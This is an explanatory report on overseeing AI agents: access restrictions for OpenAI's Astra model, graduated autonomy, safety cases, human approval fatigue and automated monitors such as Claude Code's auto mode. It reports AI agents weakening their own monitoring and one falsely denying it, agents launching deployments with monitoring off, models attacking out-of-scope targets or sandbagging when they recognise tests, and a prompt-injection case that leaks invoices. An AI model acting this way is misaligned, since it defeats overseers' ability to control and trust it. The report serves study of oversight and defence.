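OpenAI then restricted access by user. A small group of testers got Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions first, and customers of Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defensive work, were to get them next. Everyone else got a version with tighter limits. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, and the monitoring software checks more context for those accounts. On OpenAI's set of attempts to talk the model into forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%. Because about one in twelve attempts still succeeded with Astra, OpenAI also uses separate software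 to detect misuse.

These restrictions affect ordinary customers too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may flag legitimate work, including long tasks that have nothing to do with cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or Codex, a user may be able to review the flagged action and continue. In an agent that runs through the API, which lets a customer's own software call the model, the task stops. A payroll firm that built its agent this way would need a plan for a payroll run that stops partway through.

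Restricting access helps against malicious users but does little about unauthorised actions by the model, which could happen on any customer's account. For those, OpenAI relied on monitoring and on evidence that Astra was better aligned. One test, modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, tempted models to attack the surrounding systems when their task was too hard. Sol tried in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But AISI's simulations, described earlier, found that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets more often than Sol did. The case for releasing Astra was therefore stronger on misuse than on the model's own behaviour.

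The Astra case also exposed a gap in OpenAI's 2025 framework, which calls for a halt to further development of a Critical model until the company has specified the safeguards that level requires. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting the document in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, and described Astra's safeguards in the September announcement instead. It had paused parts of Astra's development and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Whether this followed the rule depends on whether the controls it wrote in August were the safeguards the framework required it to specify. A company that writes its requirements this late already knows how long each one would delay a finished product.

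### Approval that depends on the job

A Critical rating applies to Astra however a customer uses it, so the payroll firm can't tell from the rating whether its agent should be allowed to pay people. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a companion report on managing agents that addresses this kind of decision. Because people cannot approve every action in a long task, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend that people make decisions at points fixed in advance, chosen by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action.

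Guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits set by the user. Some products have already used similar checks. OpenAI's browser agent Operator asked users to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required them to watch while it used sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

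Suppose the payroll firm gives Astra three jobs. OpenAI's safeguards on the released model include software that checks the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. The table shows one reasonable way for the firm to add its own safeguards.

| | Drafting email | Merging code into production | Making payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk | Low, as long as a person sends the message | One fault can affect every client at once | Direct loss of money |
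| Reversibility | Staff can delete a draft | Staff can restore the old code, but perhaps not the data it changed or leaked | The bank may recover a payment if someone notices quickly |
| Sensitivity | High if the agent can read the whole inbox | High for code that handles personal data or security | High, because of salaries and bank details |
| Developer's checks | Monitoring for unauthorised behaviour; limits on cyber assistance | The same | The same |
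| Human approval | An employee reads and sends each draft | An engineer approves each merge, and a second approves changes to security or monitoring | A person approves every payment at first |
| Automated checks | A scan for confidential data | Tests that the agent cannot edit | A match against payroll records; an alarm for unusual amounts |
| Limits on permissions | No ability to send | No access to its own monitoring settings | No ability to add payees or raise its own limit |
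| After a good record | The agent sends routine replies | The agent merges small changes that software can reverse automatically | The agent pays known payees up to a cap |

Small changes in permissions can move a job into a different column. If the email agent is allowed to send messages, a mistake may reach a client before anyone has read it. If it can open password-reset emails, it may be able to get into the payment system. Merging code is also less reversible than it seems, because restoring the old version of a program does not bring back records the new version deleted.

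The last row of the table is an example of *graduated autonomy*, in which people relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. Bengio and colleagues recommend basing these decisions on data about the agent's performance. Some users already do something similar informally. Bengio and colleagues cite measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users let agents proceed without approval more often than newer users did, but also interrupted them more often.

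How long a record has to be depends on what a failure costs. If an agent fails at a rate p and its actions are independent, the chance of n actions without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 / n.

After n actions without a failure, the firm can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. For 3,000 emails, that limit is one failure in 1,000. If a bad email costs the firm $50, it can expect to lose at most five cents per email.

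Suppose a wrong payment costs $20,000. Keeping the expected loss at five cents per payment requires a failure rate below one in 400,000, and the firm would need 1.2 million payments without an error to show it. At 1,000 payments a month, that would take 100 years. If the firm caps unsupervised payments so that no mistake costs more than $500, it needs 30,000 error-free payments, which would take two and a half years. These costs are invented, but in general a track record can justify giving a system freedom in frequent actions where mistakes cost little, while a cap achieves much more for rare actions where mistakes are expensive.

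Even a long record can become out of date. An agent that keeps information between sessions may stop behaving as it did when the firm approved it, and a new model version would ideally start a new record. A clean record also means only that nobody noticed a failure, which is weak evidence if the reviewers approved everything without reading it.

### Where capability thresholds fail

Capability thresholds work best when test results are clear, and Astra's first results were not. OpenAI acted on the possibility that Astra was Critical, which risked delaying a model that might have turned out to be below the threshold. Its definition of Critical also leaves room for judgement, because it refers to "many" protected systems without giving a number. The expert assessments OpenAI described covered a browser and an operating system, and it decided that its evidence as a whole was enough. A company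 under more pressure to release could have judged the same results insufficient without breaking its own rules. Evaluation awareness adds to the uncertainty, since a model that recognises a test may underperform on it.

Tests also become too easy. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score shows that a model can do everything in the test, but not how much more it can do. OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better than Sol on this test and used much less text. With only 20 flaws, though, each one changes the score by five percentage points.

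A framework can also run out of levels. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's framework, so a stronger successor to Astra that also met the definition would get the same rating. The EU's code of practice for AI models guards against this by requiring at least one risk tier that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI covers such legal requirements in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has its own risk tiers.

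Even an accurate test describes a model only as it was when the developer tested it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe several ways in which a system can become more capable while its underlying model stays the same:

- **More computation per answer.** DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.
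- **Better tools and surrounding software.** Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software flaw.
- **Restricted assets.** A government might combine a model with classified data or specialised equipment that the developer never had for testing.
- **Learning and memory.** If a model goes on learning after release, it may lose some of its safety training or pick up harmful behaviour from manipulated data.
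- **Wide use.** If many organisations depend on the same model, they share its flaws, and agents that react to one another can set off a chain of failures, for example in financial markets.

The last two are partly predictions. Most current language models do not change after release, although the agents built on them often keep notes between sessions. The researchers also acknowledge that most products built on a model do not make it significantly more capable, and that testing the model itself is still necessary. Their examples are strongest for skilled teams that work hard to get more out of a model. A payroll firm is unlikely to create a new hacking ability by accident, but it can easily increase the potential harm by connecting the model to a bank account, which a test of ability would not detect.

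OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it tests again when it significantly changes how a model is available, such as by allowing customers to train it further. But it cannot retest a model for every tool that a customer connects. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers estimate what someone with a given budget could get out of a model in a given time, instead of looking for its absolute limit. They also recommend monitoring after release, which could reveal uses that nobody thought to test.

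Models working on long tasks can fail in unexpected ways even before release. The long-running model mentioned earlier, which took misaligned actions inside OpenAI, failed in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company built new tests from those failures before it restored limited access.

### A safety case for each workload

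OpenAI believes the safeguards on its commercial products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but they did not apply to the internal evaluation where the break-in began. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on employees' use of its strongest models and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Moving the capability threshold would not have corrected that judgement. After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one by one to decide which could resume.

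A *safety case* makes decisions about how much oversight a system gets more systematic. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed the method for advanced AI, on the grounds that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

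A safety case shifts the burden of proof. With a threshold, a developer adds safeguards once the evidence points to danger, so a weak test tends to favour release. With a safety case, the developer has to show that a particular use is safe, and missing evidence counts against it. For the payroll firm's code-merging job, the argument might run:

1. The agent cannot merge a change to security or monitoring without two engineers' approval. *Evidence:* the access settings, and a failed attempt to get around them.
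2. The monitor sees everything the agent does, including any other programs or agents it starts. *Evidence:* a comparison of the monitor's records with the servers' own logs.
3. The monitor and the tests catch nearly all serious faults. *Evidence:* results on faults that the engineers planted deliberately.
4. Staff can undo the damage from the remaining faults. *Evidence:* a timed restoration from backup.
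5. The argument lapses if the firm changes the model, the tools or the agent's permissions.

OpenAI's framework already calls for a similar report on the safeguards for a release. A case for each workload also covers uses that may never lead to a release, such as an experiment or an internal tool.

OpenAI proposed this in October 2026, after two coding agents used by its own staff weakened the monitoring of their work and one falsely denied doing so. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports that neither agent was stopped automatically, because neither incident received the highest severity rating. OpenAI had also seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off.

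OpenAI wants each type of workload to have its own safety case for monitoring, and it intends to have software shut down any workload that lacks one. It was still developing the system, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before external release. OpenAI relies most on sealed environments and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains that employees can later give a model access to Slack, source code and internal infrastructure, so alignment and real-time monitoring matter more at that stage. OpenAI says that the new requirements slow its releases and that it has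 held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its standards.

Automatic termination would be an improvement if it worked, because an unmonitored workload would stop by default instead of continuing until someone noticed it. But software can check only simple conditions, such as whether a monitor is running and whether its alerts reach anyone. It can't easily assess whether the written argument is sound, so reviewers have to do that, and reviewers employed by the developer have the same reasons as their colleagues to want the work to continue.

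Deciding how broad to make the categories is also difficult. "Merging code" covers both a corrected spelling mistake and a change to the payment system, so anyone writing a single case for all of it would have to treat every change as high-risk or overlook the few that are. Narrower categories would fit the risks better, but someone would have to write many more cases and keep them up to date.

OpenAI's plan also covers only its own workloads, and the 2024 proposal does not cover companies that build products on other developers' models. The payroll firm would have to write its own case, and the second and third steps of the argument above would require records and test results that may exist only on OpenAI's servers.

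## Human approval and review

People can check an agent's work before it starts, at every step, while it runs or after it has finished. The payroll firm uses two of these arrangements. An engineer inspects finished code before it merges, and a person approves each payment. All of these checks use the same limited human attention.

| | Demand on attention | What easily gets past |
| --- | --- | --- |
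| Approving each action | Seconds per prompt, but possibly hundreds of prompts a day, in the middle of other work | A harmful step that looks like the harmless ones before it |
| Approving a plan | One careful reading per task | Anything the agent does that the plan didn't mention |
| Watching and interrupting | Continuous, for as long as the agent runs | Steps the agent takes faster than a person can read |
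| Reviewing samples | Whatever the company decides to spend | A single harmful action |
| Inspecting the finished work | Grows with the amount of work and its difficulty | Side effects that don't show in the result |

Sampling is good at finding habits and bad at finding accidents. If reviewers look at a share s of an agent's actions and recognise a harmful one with probability q, their chance of finding at least one of k harmful actions is

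1 − (1 − s × q)^k.

Suppose reviewers look at 5% of an agent's actions and recognise 80% of the harmful ones they see. They have a 4% chance of catching any given harmful action. If the agent makes the same mistake 50 times, they have an 87% chance of catching it at least once, but most of the damage may be done by then. Sampling therefore suits routine emails much better than payments.

### Approving each action

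Claude Code showed permission prompts by default until August 2026, when Anthropic began replacing most of them with *auto mode*. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's evidence for the change.

Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. That rate doesn't by itself show careless review, because most commands a coding agent proposes are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. But many users had stopped looking at the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

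To find out whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The research firm recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran even if they did.

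The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed, so having a person approve every command would have added almost nothing to the classifier. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%) and let 110 through.

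Testers also stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so part of the decline could come from differences between the people who saw it early and those who saw it late.

Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product, and it benefits when customers let agents run for longer. The testers had no code of their own to protect, which probably made them less careful than usual, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The test covered only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A fair comparison also needs the classifier's false positive rate.

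Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The company had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had mostly chosen their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

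### What the approver can see

Some of these failures may be the fault of the prompts. A prompt usually shows a command and leaves the user to work out its effects, and a short command can run a long script that the prompt doesn't display. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. (Some cases involved both.)

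An approval request can describe the next step clearly and still leave out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent reads a supplier's note containing hidden instructions and copies the raw invoices into a report. It then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

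The researchers had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
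| The same facts, with the combined effect of the steps spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information helped a good deal. It is less certain that arranging it better helped further, because the difference between the last two rows could be chance. The volunteers also had far more reason to be suspicious than real users, who rarely see unsafe requests. The better prompts took 33 seconds each to answer, compared with 16 for the simplest ones, so 100 of them would take 55 minutes instead of 27, and a company that wants people to read them has to send fewer.

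People without a software background can do better than Anthropic's testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach.

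The task was much easier than the testers'. There were only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third concerned overreach. The overreach was also milder. Most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would call dangerous. Yan's figure and Anthropic's are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that how much people catch varies greatly with the number and clarity of the prompts.

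Yan also tested two ways of asking for approval less often. In one, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. Participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach. The model had referred all seven overreaching actions, so a person had approved every one that went ahead.

In the other, participants set rules in advance for categories such as spending money or deleting things, and blocked only about 40%. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions came back to them during the day. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time participants spent setting them.

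### Approving plans and interrupting

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes the whole task, and the user can still change it easily. But the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans, because they may reject a plan when they would prefer a different design, and nobody planted dangerous plans to see how many they would notice.

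Approving a plan also doesn't control what the agent decides later. In the payroll firm's accident, an employee could sensibly have approved a plan to run the tests and correct the tax codes, because the agent turned to the database password only after the tests failed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. For plan approval to work, departures from the plan have to be detected and referred to a person for a decision.

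Many experienced users rely on interruption instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

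Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. Many interruptions have little to do with preventing harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and in 17% of cases they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data can't show how many harmful steps users failed to interrupt.

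A person can easily watch an agent that works briefly, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will read a screen attentively for that long. Human involvement was also lower on harder work. Among tool calls made by customers' own agents, 87% had some human involvement on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

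Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. The longest turns lengthened steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so something other than the models' ability seems to have limited their length. Inside Anthropic, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, but acknowledges that this isn't directly comparable with its own running times.

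The evidence supports the claim that models can finish longer tasks than most users assign, but it doesn't establish how much autonomy they should have. A user who keeps tasks well below the agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, may be judging soundly how much failure they can tolerate. Anthropic's internal figures are more persuasive because success rose as intervention fell, but its staff know the agent unusually well and can get help from the people who built it.

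### Inspecting the finished work

A person who checks only the final result still has to be able to recognise when it is wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a large technology company to supervise an agent that browses the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed the agent's log when it listed three items added to a pizza order, although the basket held only two.

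The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their final accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Throughout the project, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. These studies are very small, but they give reason not to judge a review tool by how quickly or confidently people use it.

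Software companies have used code review for decades. A colleague reads each proposed change, called a *pull request*, before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, output per developer had roughly doubled, and about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code.

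The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold over early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a human-written review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Roughly another half were approved without comment in both periods.

The absolute numbers are easier to interpret than these shares. Suppose the company began with 100 pull requests and ended with 310, and that the shares and totals start from the same period. The number with a written human comment would have risen from 39 to 65, roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. The number that no person reviewed would have risen from 11 to 99. Reviewers did more work than before, but the volume of code grew much faster.

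It is unclear whether this did any damage. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps some of the earlier review had been unnecessary. He and colleagues consider these results evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures miss defects that nobody has found yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on its use, so the shift is probably smaller at most firms.

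### Fatigue, automation bias and loss of skill

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention that comes from repeatedly answering similar prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when a deadline was close.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion because the system is usually right, can affect even an attentive reviewer. *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article published by the World Economic Forum, cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors around 55% of the time even though they had information in front of them that would have revealed the system's mistake. The EU's AI Act requires overseers of high-risk systems to stay alert to this bias, but being told about a bias is seldom enough to overcome it.

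Loss of skill is slower and harder to reverse. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that operators get less practice as machines do more, and so are less prepared to take over when the machines fail. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same happens with AI agents, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". A lawyer who only reviews contracts drafted by AI may gradually lose the ability to notice a missing clause, and one who starts their career that way may never develop it.

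They also describe how training could make the problem worse. Developers train models partly on what users approve, so if tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could produce agents that are better at getting approval and harder to check.

The evidence for fatigue is stronger than the evidence for loss of skill. Anthropic's test and long experience with security warnings both support fatigue well. For loss of skill among people who oversee agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on research into other kinds of automation and on users' own accounts. One study they cite found less brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that doesn't measure whether an engineer can still find a bug. The fall in detection within Anthropic's sessions isn't evidence of lost skill either, since reviewers might recover after a night's sleep.

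One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long task, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them. The reply is reasonable, but there is little evidence so far about how far reviewers can adapt, which a company could measure over a few years.

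### Fewer prompts or better decisions

Anthropic concludes that software should take over routine approvals. The best argument for this is that many users have already stopped reviewing commands, so a classifier often adds a check where there was none. Anthropic also argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action, because such laws would slow people down without necessarily making them safer.

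A modelling paper, *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), supports part of this argument. It treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and finds that sending more actions to a reviewer who is getting tired can make an agent less safe. A rough calculation with Anthropic's detection rates shows how. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions, ten of them dangerous and spread evenly. If a person reviews every action and notices 17% of the dangerous ones among the first 50 and 5% after that, they will stop about 0.6 of the ten on average. Now suppose software selects 20 actions for review, including eight of the dangerous ones. At the 17% rate, the person will stop about 1.4 on average, even though two dangerous actions never reach them. More than eight of the ten will still go through.

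That remainder is the main reason to redesign human review as well. Mitchell and colleagues would have agents complete a coherent piece of work and then present all of it for review, so that people can judge related actions together. For consequential steps, reviewers might have to write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Employers would limit how long anyone reviews without a break, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. The person approving the work should not benefit from its approval.

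These measures take up working time, and users may dislike the ones that slow them down. Tracking how long employees spend on each decision can reveal that they have stopped reading, but it is also workplace surveillance, and employees who know about it can wait before clicking.

Both approaches would have people answer fewer prompts, but they differ on how much effort to put into the decisions that remain. In Yan's experiment, a model picked out every overreaching action and people still approved nearly half of them, so better selection of what people review may not be enough by itself. The case for replacing human approval is fairly strong for frequent commands that software can judge reliably, but much weaker for rare decisions that depend on something only the customer knows, such as whether a payment is owed.

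Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems. Its experiment measured how well people spot one bad command in a stream of routine ones, which may not predict how well they would review a high-stakes change. A company can test its own reviewers by planting known errors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. The payroll firm could add a false payment to the approval queue every week or two, with the bank transfer disabled, and would know within a year whether its approver catches half of them or nearly all.

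## Automated monitoring of AI agents

The classifier that blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment is an automated monitor. Software of this kind can check every action an agent takes without fatigue. But when it checks millions of actions a day, even a small error rate produces thousands of errors. According to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI models as monitors during training, testing and deployment.

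### From an action to a decision

Suppose the payroll firm's agent has just written the command that would correct the tax codes in the live database. In a typical monitoring system the command goes through four steps before it runs:

1. **Logging.** The software that carries out the agent's tool calls stores the command, the time, the session and the credentials the agent would use.
2. **Cheap filter.** A small or fast model scores the command or gives a yes-or-no answer. It flags anything that might be harmful, including a good deal that isn't, and lets the rest through.
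3. **Closer examination.** A stronger model, or the same model with time to reason, compares the flagged command with what the user asked for.
4. **Decision.** The system lets the command run, blocks it and tells the agent why, or refers it to a person.

Some systems run these steps after the action. That avoids delaying the agent, but the tax codes would already have changed by the time anyone objected.

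The right decision here depends mostly on how the employee worded the request. The employee asked the agent to find out why the payslips were wrong, so nobody had authorised a change and a careful monitor would block the command. If the employee had asked the agent to "sort out the tax codes", the monitor would also need information about whether the database was live, which the command might not include.

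### What a monitor can read

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions | What the agent does to files, accounts and systems | The purpose, and any effects that don't show in the command |
| Chain of thought | Plans and intentions, sometimes before the agent acts on them | Anything the model doesn't write down |
| Internal activations | Patterns linked to a topic or behaviour, whether or not the text shows them | Patterns that nobody has trained the monitor to recognise |
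| Messages between agents | Which agent gave an instruction, and what it asked for | Contact through channels the monitor doesn't cover |

*Internal activations* are the numbers a model computes while it processes text. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on those activations. Running a probe takes little extra compute because the model has already produced the activations, and developers have begun to use simple probes in some products. A company that rents a model on someone else's servers usually can't read its activations, so the payroll firm would have to rely on the model's developer to run probes.

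*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, finds that monitors with access to an agent's chain of thought generally outperform monitors that receive only its actions, and that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. In the paper's tests of weak models monitoring strong agents, the monitors did better with more computing time to think, and the extra time helped more when they could also read the chain of thought. Asking the agent follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning behind the answers also improved detection. Chains of thought may not stay this informative, however, since Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening.

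Anthropic made the opposite choice for Claude Code and withheld the agent's reasoning from its classifier. The two results are compatible because the monitors are designed to detect different problems. An agent's reasoning is most useful to a monitor when the agent intends to do something it shouldn't. But an agent that deletes the wrong files while trying to help has no bad intention to reveal, and its sincere argument for deleting them may lead a monitor to approve the deletion.

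A request passed from one agent to another can look authorised when it isn't. If a main agent tells a subagent to delete some records, the instruction appears where a user's request normally would. A monitor that checked only the subagent would treat the deletion as the user's request. Claude Code therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, while the monitor can still compare it with what the user wrote. It also checks the subagent's actions as they happen and reviews the whole record before the main agent receives the result. If this final review finds a problem, the main agent still receives the result, but with a warning attached.

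### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes the design in unusual detail. Auto mode first sorts actions by type. Reading and searching files can't change anything, so those actions skip the classifier. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip it, because programmers can review them later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code. Most other actions go to the classifier, including terminal commands, web requests and subagent launches.

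The classifier's first stage gives a one-word answer, and Anthropic instructs it to lean towards blocking. If it would block the action, a second stage reads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic measured the *false positive rate*, which is the share of harmless actions that a check wrongly flags, and the *false negative rate*, which is the share of harmful actions that it lets through.

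| | False positives, 10,000 real tool calls | False negatives, 52 real dangerous actions | False negatives, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also cleared about one in nine of the dangerous actions that the first stage had correctly flagged.

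The 17% miss rate is the more important figure for safety, but it is also less certain. It comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which a classifier might also be more likely to miss.

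In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't necessarily agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

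#### What the classifier receives

The March version gave the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's own prose so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It removed the tools' outputs because web pages and files can contain *prompt injections*, which are hidden instructions meant to take over an agent. A separate program scans those outputs and, if something looks suspicious, adds a warning before the agent reads them.

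Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. It did worse on the set of real dangerous actions when it also received the agent's prose and the tools' outputs. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

This design gives the classifier little information about the agent's surroundings. If an agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or guessed. Anthropic accepted this limitation in return for protection against injected instructions.

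Users can add their own limits. According to *Permission modes*, Anthropic's current documentation for Claude Code, the classifier treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block the action. But it rereads the instruction from the conversation each time, so the limit can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation. A firm that needs a guarantee has to write a fixed rule instead.

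#### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user goes back to approving actions by hand. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent would take an average of 5,000 harmless actions to collect 20 false blocks if the errors were independent, but in practice they cluster. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the customer's systems.

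The return to manual approval only works if somebody is there. Under the March design, an agent running without a user was shut down at that point. Anthropic has since changed this so that, in an unattended run with no way to ask for permission, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. Long jobs are therefore less likely to be stopped by false alarms, but a persistent agent can also keep looking for a way around the block. If Anthropic's server returns no verdict, for instance because the check timed out, Claude Code denies the action.

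Auto mode also did well in later tests by outside firms, though Anthropic arranged them. Anthropic had Apollo Research insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. It then strengthened the classifier and let Apollo test it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, mostly because Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would destroy unsaved work.

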